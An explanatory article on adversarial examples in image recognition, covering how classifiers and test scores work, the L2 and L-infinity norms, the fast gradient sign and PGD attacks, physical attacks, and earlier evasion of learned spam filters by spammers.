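# Adversarial examples in image recognition: a long-documented limitation of learned classifiers

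## Image classifiers and what a test score measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained classifier mislabel it, although its correct label has not changed. In image recognition the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. A program can label a photograph correctly, then give a nearly identical copy an unrelated label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013 in deep neural networks, the type of program used in modern image recognition. The broader problem is older, since by 2004 spammers could get past learned email filters by adding innocent words to their messages.

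Machine-learning researchers now treat vulnerability to adversarial examples as a known limitation of classifiers that learn from data. They have reduced it but not eliminated it. How far anyone could have foreseen it depends first on what an image classifier's test score measures.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each pixel of a greyscale image holds one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), as Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and each pixel of a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 × 224 one, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528. Listed in a fixed order, the numbers form a vector, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A slight change to the image moves that point a short distance.

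A classifier is a function that assigns labels to images. Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, writes it as f(x, W), where x is the image and W stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For small colour images and ten classes, the classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input and outputs ten scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score. In the simplest version, the linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

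Most classifiers also turn their scores into probabilities. The standard method, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of the winning class is the classifier's confidence, and it depends only on the gaps between scores. Multiplying all three scores by five leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence from 67% to 99%. High confidence is therefore not in itself evidence that the image resembles anything in the training data.

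The decision boundary is the surface made up of points where the two highest scores tie, and it separates regions with different labels. Any change that moves an image across this surface, however small, changes the label the classifier assigns.

Most experiments on adversarial examples use convolutional networks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reviewed methods of this kind for reading handwritten characters. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say 5 × 5 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, usually with a simple nonlinear step in between, and the last layers combine everything into class scores. Sharing weights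 also greatly reduces the number a network needs. Connecting all 150,528 inputs separately to just 1,000 units would take about 150 million weights, whereas the whole network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) has 60 million, spread over five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

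Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on a labelled example. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. In the three-class case above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this over many batches of examples.

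The same calculus can be applied to the input, with the weights held fixed, to find how the loss would change if each pixel changed. This gives a second gradient, with one entry per pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient in ordinary training, also computes this one efficiently. Anyone who has the network's weights can therefore find, with little computation, which small changes to an image would increase the loss most.

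### Three datasets

Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature.

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, of which 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes its test set as 1,000 randomly selected images from each class.
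- ImageNet holds over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), though most experiments use the 1,000-class subset from its annual competition, with about 1.3 million training images.

Progress on all three was fast enough to make image recognition look close to solved. For MNIST, *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists error rates from 12% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or some 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images. The ImageNet competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. Birchfield reports that the winning error rate fell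 from 28.2% to 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a person.

### Measuring a small change

Researchers mostly use one of two norms to define a "slight" alteration. Both reduce the perturbation, which is the list of differences between the altered image's pixel values and the original's, to one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single difference, ignoring its sign. If an alteration changes four pixel values by 3, −4, 0 and 0, its L2 norm is 5 and its L-infinity norm is 4.

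The L-infinity and L2 norms can give very different measures of a perturbation's size. Raising each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 55. Raising only one value by 55 gives 55 under both norms. The first change is invisible and the second is a coloured speck, yet their L2 norms are about the same. A limit on perturbation size, conventionally written ε, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses and whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or, as in many papers, from 0 to 1.

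### What the score estimates

A test score is the share of held-out images that a classifier labels correctly. By itself, it describes performance on only those images. To generalize to other images, researchers assume that the training and test images are independent draws from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. This is known as the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Google's introductory machine-learning course lists it under the heading "The ML fine print". *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states that without some such assumption, there is no reason to draw conclusions from data in one distribution about performance on another.

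MNIST shows how much work it can take to make the assumption true. The US standards institute NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees, which it intended for training, and from high-school students, which it intended for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner. LeCun and colleagues thought that sensible conclusions should not depend on which set was used for which purpose, so they mixed the two. They used 30,000 digits from each source for training and 5,000 from each for the public test set, with no writer in both the training and test sets. This mixing made MNIST's training and test images match, but nothing guarantees such a match when a classifier is used outside the benchmark.

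Suppose that images and their correct labels, written (x, y), are drawn from a distribution D. The expected error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a new image drawn from D. This probability cannot be computed directly because D is unknown, but the error on a test set estimates it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this inference: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. samples from D, and there must be enough of them.

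For n test images, the standard deviation of the estimated error rate is at most √(0.25/n). *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that with 10,000 images this is half a percentage point, so the test error lies within about one point of the true error 95% of the time. A bound that holds for finite samples, without the large-sample approximation, requires about 15,000 images for the same precision. For a classifier with an error rate near 1%, 10,000 images put the estimate within roughly 0.2 points. It is harder to keep the test set independent. Once researchers use its scores to choose their next model, the set is no longer independent of that model, and the textbook warns that with 20 classifiers at least one score may well be misleading.

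So a good test score is solid evidence only of a low average error rate on images sampled the same way as the test images.

### Average error and worst-case error

An attacker can study the classifier and then choose an alteration of up to ε for each image. Performance against such an attacker is a different quantity from performance on unaltered random draws. In the table, E is the average over draws (x, y) from D, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

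| | Average error | Worst-case error within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | E[ 1( f(x) ≠ y ) ] | E[ max 1( f(x′) ≠ y ) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Meaning | The chance that f mislabels a fresh image | The chance that f mislabels at least one point within ε of a fresh image |
| Matching accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the right-hand quantity adversarial risk and write it with a general loss instead of a count of errors. They want ε to be small enough that the correct label is the same throughout the neighbourhood, since otherwise a change of output would not be a mistake.

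The unaltered image is one of the candidates for x′, so the worst-case error is never smaller than the average error. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference between them the boundary risk, which is the chance that a classifier labels an image correctly but mislabels something very close to it. The definitions don't limit how large this difference can be.

Suppose a camera produces only even pixel values, except that in one photograph out of a million a fault adds 1 to the top-left value. A classifier labels an image correctly if all its values are even and wrongly otherwise, so its average error is one in a million. About 99 out of 100 test sets of 10,000 images would contain no faulty photograph, and the classifier would score 100% on them. Yet every photograph the camera takes is either misclassified already or would be if one pixel value changed by 1. The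 worst-case error within ε = 1 is therefore 100% under either norm.

This classifier shows only what is logically possible, since no sensible training procedure would produce it, but real classifiers can come surprisingly close. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with two classes, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the unaltered digits. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. Because the model is linear, they could calculate the most damaging perturbation exactly, so the 99% doesn't depend on how well they searched for one. Changes of this size are visible, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

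No such exact calculation is practical for deep networks, so researchers estimate the worst-case error by running an attack and counting its successes. If the attack misses some of the points the classifier gets wrong, the classifier looks safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues describe this estimate as biased downwards, and adding test images does not correct the bias. A fresh test set does give an unbiased estimate of the average error.

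Researchers also disagree somewhat over which points should count. Uesato and colleagues count only altered images that the distribution D could produce. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes every point within ε. The review adds that such a point need not follow D, and for that reason it separates the study of adversarial examples from the study of generalisation. If the fault in the imaginary camera were repaired, so that odd values never occurred, the worst-case error would fall to zero under the narrower definition but stay at 100% under the wider one.

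A high test score was never evidence of worst-case correctness, but it is less clear whether researchers should have expected tiny changes to an image to fool their classifiers. The formula for average error leaves out slightly altered versions of an image, and anyone could have seen this before 2013. However, a classifier can have the same average error whether its mistakes lie close to ordinary photographs or far from them, and there were decent reasons to hope that they lay far away. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that when classes are well separated, one would expect a classifier to give the same label to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel.

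## What counts as an adversarial example

To test whether classifiers meet that expectation, researchers need a definition that a program can check. Suppose a classifier f correctly labels an image x as y. Under the definition that most experiments use, a second image x′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

1. The classifier's label changes: f(x′) ≠ y.
2. The perturbation stays within the cap: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
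3. The correct label does not change: it is still y for x′.

A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third requires someone to know the correct label of an image that nobody has seen before. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) represent this person with a "labelling oracle", a function that returns the label people would give, or a garbage class if the image has no sensible label. Yet their formal definition of an ordinary adversarial example lists only the first two conditions. They assume the third holds, meaning that no perturbation within ε changes what people would call the image.

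The cap is the least essential of the three conditions. If an image altered by more than ε still shows a y but gets the wrong label, it is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, although an experiment with that cap will not count it.

### The norm as a stand-in for human judgement

The L2 and L-infinity norms are poor measures of how different two images look to a person. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch easily recognisable. A change that hardly anyone would notice can also have a large norm. Moving a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes values along the edge by 255, the largest L-infinity norm possible.

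A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as solving image recognition itself. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a distance that agreed fully with human labels would have to place every image of a cat closer to every other image of a cat than to an image of anything else. Anyone who had such a measure could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

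*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of the distance between images with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different, and none matched. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal responses of a neural network, correlated well with how visible people found the changes. But such a measure relies on the same kind of network whose weaknesses it is supposed to reveal. Some researchers ask people directly. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of machine-read ballots, six US election security experts looked at printed examples and chose the noise levels they considered undetectable.

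### What the attacker wants and knows

The cap ε limits what an attacker may do. A full threat model also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim that a classifier is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance, f(x′) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder. They can also be more informative, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

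A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, but may be able to submit images and see the resulting labels or probabilities, or may have the training data. It can also build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. A classifier that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. White-box testing is still the usual choice. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives its attacker the architecture, weights, gradients and details of the defence, but allows only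 input perturbations within ε.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest white-box attack in 2014. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the image x and compute the loss L for the correct label y.
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Discard the size of each entry and keep only its sign, +1 or −1.
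4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the image.

As a formula, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's slope times that pixel's change. The L-infinity cap applies to every pixel separately, so a large change to one pixel doesn't reduce the change allowed to another. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, regardless of the size of its slope. If three pixels have slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 3, and ε is 1, the best changes are +1, −1 and +1, for a predicted rise of 3.52.

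The best-known adversarial example came from this method. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They applied the method with ε = 0.007. The resulting image looks identical to the original to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so the perturbation was close to the smallest that an 8-bit image file can store.

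Success on one picture could be a fluke, so the researchers also attacked whole test sets. The maxout networks in the table are neural networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with a single layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
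| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST perturbations are far larger than the panda's. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to compare with either, because preprocessing left the images' pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The networks all date from 2014 and had no defences. A single gradient calculation per image, with no search, was enough to make ordinary classifiers of the time fail on most of their test images. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that the networks behave too much like linear models.

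### Projected gradient descent

The fast method uses the slopes at the original image, and these change as the image changes. A natural improvement is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moving each pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at every step. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step computes

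xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Under the L-infinity norm the projection is simple: it resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) With α = 2/255 and ten steps, a pixel value could drift by 20/255, but if ε is 8/255 the projection stops it there. The attack usually begins from a random point within the cap instead of the original image, and the attacker can repeat it from several such points and keep the worst result.

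In a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the target label t, and each step lowers that loss instead of raising it, which makes t more probable. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network considered least likely for the original photograph. They compared methods at ε = 16 out of 255, each on its own random sample of 102 ImageNet photographs. The network still labelled 36.3% correctly after the fast method, but only 1.0% after the iterated attack towards the least likely class. Someone who tested only the fast method would have thought the network much safer than it was.

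To examine whether a better attack could outdo PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The results are decent evidence for the networks they tested, but they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

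### Hard cases

**Rotations and shifts.** Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations for each image and counted it as a failure if any of them caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The resulting images lie far outside the usual norm caps, but they are adversarial examples because the researchers searched for rotations and shifts that would cause errors without changing what the image shows. If a classifier gets a photo wrong because the camera was accidentally tilted, that is an ordinary error.

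**Visible stickers.** In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a small, garish printed sticker next to the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. This example is more debatable, but it qualifies because the banana is still there and "toaster" is wrong whether or not "banana" is still the correct label. One could argue that the correct label has changed, since ImageNet allows only one per image and the sticker is a prominent new object. But the sticker is not a toaster, and pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

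Road signs are a clearer case, since a stop sign with stickers on it is plainly still a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used black and white stickers that resembled graffiti to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They built the classifier themselves and gave it images already cropped to the sign, so the result doesn't show that a complete driving system would have made the same error.

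**Printed and 3D-printed objects.** An object has no pixel values, and the camera takes a new picture every time, so there is no single x from which to measure x′. Kurakin and colleagues applied the cap before printing, then photographed the printouts with a phone. About two thirds of the images altered by the fast method at ε = 16 still got a wrong label, compared with about a fifth of the unaltered ones. The attack on the least likely class was much stronger than the fast method on the digital files but weaker on paper, where 60% of its photographed images got the correct label. Its finer perturbations were apparently lost in printing and photographing. These 2016 attacks made no allowance for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment on six images, at ε from 2 to 16, with attacks that used the classifier's output on the photographs,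 and in many cases accuracy fell to zero.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, altered the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle. Their method looks for a texture that raises the average probability of the target label over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors. Out of 100 photographs of the finished turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else that was wrong and 2 as a turtle. People would still call the object a turtle, so the misclassified photographs meet the definition. The only difference from the digital case is that the method measures ε, the size of the alteration, in the rendered views, which are closer to what an observer would see.

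**Images that people disagree about.** These images stay within the cap but fail the third condition. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, a standard cap for that dataset, and ran a small human study on the images that fooled their best model. From this study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images, so people would score only about 90%. Images that no longer fit their label are not adversarial examples, since the model may have been right to change its answer, but the usual scoring counts them as mistakes.

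Tramèr and colleagues deliberately produced such images by searching for small changes that turn one MNIST digit into another. With ε = 0.3, slightly above the 0.25 used in 2014, an automated search changed the label people gave to 21% of digits. With ε = 0.4, changes made by hand did so for 88%. They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation within 0.4 could alter its correct label. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time because, as guaranteed, it kept its original label after the digit had become a different one.

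How people classify an image also depends on viewing conditions. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations that transfer well between computer vision models also influence people who have only a limited time to look. The definition of an adversarial example therefore has to assume an observer with enough time to look properly, though this assumption is usually left unstated.

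An unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong is an ordinary test error, not an adversarial example. Its perturbation has norm zero and its correct label is unchanged, so it meets any version of the definition that does not require f to label x correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this requirement. Such an image does count towards the worst-case error within ε, but calling it an adversarial example would erase the distinction between errors caused by deliberate changes and ordinary errors. The definition also excludes meaningless patterns that a classifier labels with confidence, since they have no correct label to preserve.

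### Do real attackers need to be subtle?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They focus on who supplied the input, so they would count the unaltered photograph if an attacker had submitted it. The cap on perturbations looks odd under this definition, because attackers may not need to keep their changes small. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match need to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Spammers who send advertisements as images compose them from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

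Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes might help an attacker deny responsibility or avoid detection for longer, but an attacker who could not make them would use a cruder method. They were not persuaded by the popular example of an altered stop sign, because covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier. More than fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed that the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and can change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. To show what this assumption leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under those rules, by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. The network made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

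In reply, Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm cap matches real threats poorly, but say it gives researchers a well-defined problem on which they can make claims precise enough to refute. They also argue that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. This argument is convincing when attackers can edit the image file, but less so when they must work through a camera, because printing destroyed many of the finest perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues tested.

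Small perturbations are worth studying for reasons besides attacks. A deliberate search for the worst input can reveal failures too rare to show up in random tests, such as errors on a camera's occasional faulty photographs. Small perturbations also give unusually clear evidence about what a classifier has learned. People can disagree about how much a sticker or a rotation changes a scene, but a photograph of a panda and its slightly perturbed copy show the same thing.

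The test case has been less useful as a guide to security. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm cap as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote in 2018 that the best solutions essentially optimised for the cap itself and did not seem to carry over.

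## Learned filters that were fooled before 2014

Spammers were evading learned email filters ten years before Goodfellow and colleagues altered their photograph of a panda. Evasion means altering an input after training so that a learned classifier, such as a spam filter, misjudges it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that essentially all learning methods of the time assumed that the source of the data does not react to the classifier. Spammers break this assumption by changing their emails to get past the filter.

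### How good words get past a filter

Most of these filters were linear classifiers. They gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message, and blocked the message if the total was above a threshold. In naive Bayes, the most popular method, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 0.1% of spam messages and 2% of legitimate ones has a weight of ln(0.1/2), or about −3.

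An example adapted from Biggio's keynote talk *Wild Patterns* (2025) uses a spam filter that adds up word weights and blocks messages that score above zero. A spam message contains "start", with a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", with +1 each. It scores 6, so the filter blocks it. The filter has also learned negative weights for "university" (−3) and "campus" (−4), which are typical of legitimate mail. If the spammer adds "campus", the score falls to 2. Adding "university" lowers it to −1, and the filter delivers the message with its sales pitch intact. In Biggio's version, the spammer adds only "campus" but also misspells two words as "st4rt" and "b4ng". The filter has no weights for the misspellings, so the score drops by another 3 points, also to −1.

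Paul Graham, who did much to popularise Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find the good words needed to fool them, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the jargon of their work, which differ from one recipient to the next. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tested this for a conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that only 0.04% of the messages altered by adding random words got through.

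He then sent the same spam message to one user 10,000 times, each time with different random words. A hidden remote image in each message let him detect whether it had arrived. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter, which a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called "evil". It identified a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In the Python mailing list thread *spam classification breaker*, one reader guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The words were personal, as Graham had said, but an attacker with feedback could still discover them. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical because it took thousands of messages to reach one person and any email program that blocks remote images would stop it.

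Dalvi and colleagues studied a much stronger attacker, who knows every weight in the filter. They treated filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost and each delivered message has a value. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and gives up if that cost exceeds the value of delivery. If every added word has the same cost, the best strategy is to add missing words starting with those that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

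The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. An attacker who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 through.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to anticipate the attack. When a message looks legitimate, this filter also counts the probability of the spam messages that an attacker could have turned into it. It missed only 93 spam messages when the attacker added words and 164 when the attacker used synonyms. However, the comparison favoured the defence, because the filter was given the attacker's costs while the attacker did not know that the defence existed. When both sides adapted in turn over a longer contest, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.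 Once spammers had overused a good word, the retrained filter stopped treating it as good, so they dropped the word and it became useful again.

### Finding the words by trial and error

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, but they can open an account and see which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how far an attacker can get with only this feedback. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last accepted message and the first blocked one differ by a single word, so both probably lie close to the decision boundary. If adding a word to the first blocked message gets it delivered, that word must have a negative weight.

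An attacker can disguise a spam message with few changes by starting from any message the filter accepts and working back towards the spam. Each step either undoes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with a single new one, and the attacker keeps it only if the filter still accepts the result. The attacker stops when no step works. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a linear filter that records only whether each word is present, this disguise never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words. They also proved that determining whether a given word can affect the filter's decision at all is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so an attacker can evade a filter without being able to reconstruct it.

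They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (logistic regression), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The attacker needed to change a median of 23 words to fool naive Bayes and 10 to fool maximum entropy, and more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the optimum. Finding these changes took a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut these medians to about 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes per message. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's answer.

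A spammer would rather have one list of words that works for many messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Words much commoner in public texts than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
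| The first words that tests show to be good | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words that tests can find | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, since so many spammers were already using them.

Of the two filters, the one that scored better in testing was easier to evade, a pattern that became familiar in later research on images. With both set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But an attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer words to defeat it, because it gave some individual words very large weights.

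The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters did about as well as they had before the attacks. But the test messages used the same word lists as the retraining messages, so the experiment shows only that a filter can recover from an attack once it has been retrained on it. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

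### Sorting attacks, and training for the worst

By 2006 there were enough attacks to need sorting. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified them on three scales:

- **Influence:** a causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory one leaves training alone.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
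- **Specificity:** a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs, while an indiscriminate one settles for any success.

Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack in this scheme. "Targeted" means something different here than in work on images. Barreno and colleagues also recommended assuming that attackers know the learning algorithm. Their defences against exploratory attacks mostly hid information from the attacker or added randomness, and they described these ideas as speculative.

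In the same year, Globerson and Roweis built an attacker into training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* lists their paper, *Nightmare at Test Time*, among several that explicitly allow for corrupted data. Their method solves a minimax problem, looking for the weights with the smallest loss after an imaginary opponent has deleted the features whose removal would increase the loss most. In Biggio's example, an opponent who could delete one word would remove "start", which supplies a third of the spam message's score. A filter trained against this opponent has to spread its evidence over more words. Globerson and Roweis also applied the method to pairs of MNIST digits, so worst-case training on images existed seven years before Szegedy and colleagues reported their results. However, the opponent erased whole pixels rather than slightly changing many of them.

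*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, recounts that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. As the volume grew in 2006 and 2007, defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracted the text. Spammers started adding random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Defenders then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. People were thus altering images on a large scale to defeat software years before 2013, but the noise was plainly visible and nobody had computed it against a particular model.

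### Gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers

An attacker needs only a list of weights to evade a linear filter, because each word adds the same amount to the score of any message that contains it. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no such list exists. Some researchers hoped this made nonlinear classifiers safer.

An experiment by Šrndić and Laskov in 2013 seemed to support them. They detected malicious PDF files with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between its decision boundary and the training examples. Their SVM used an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples and allows a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with 0.025% of malicious files against this SVM, compared with 50% against a linear classifier, and they concluded that the nonlinearity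 must be the reason. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Its failure was weak evidence that the SVM would withstand an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers.

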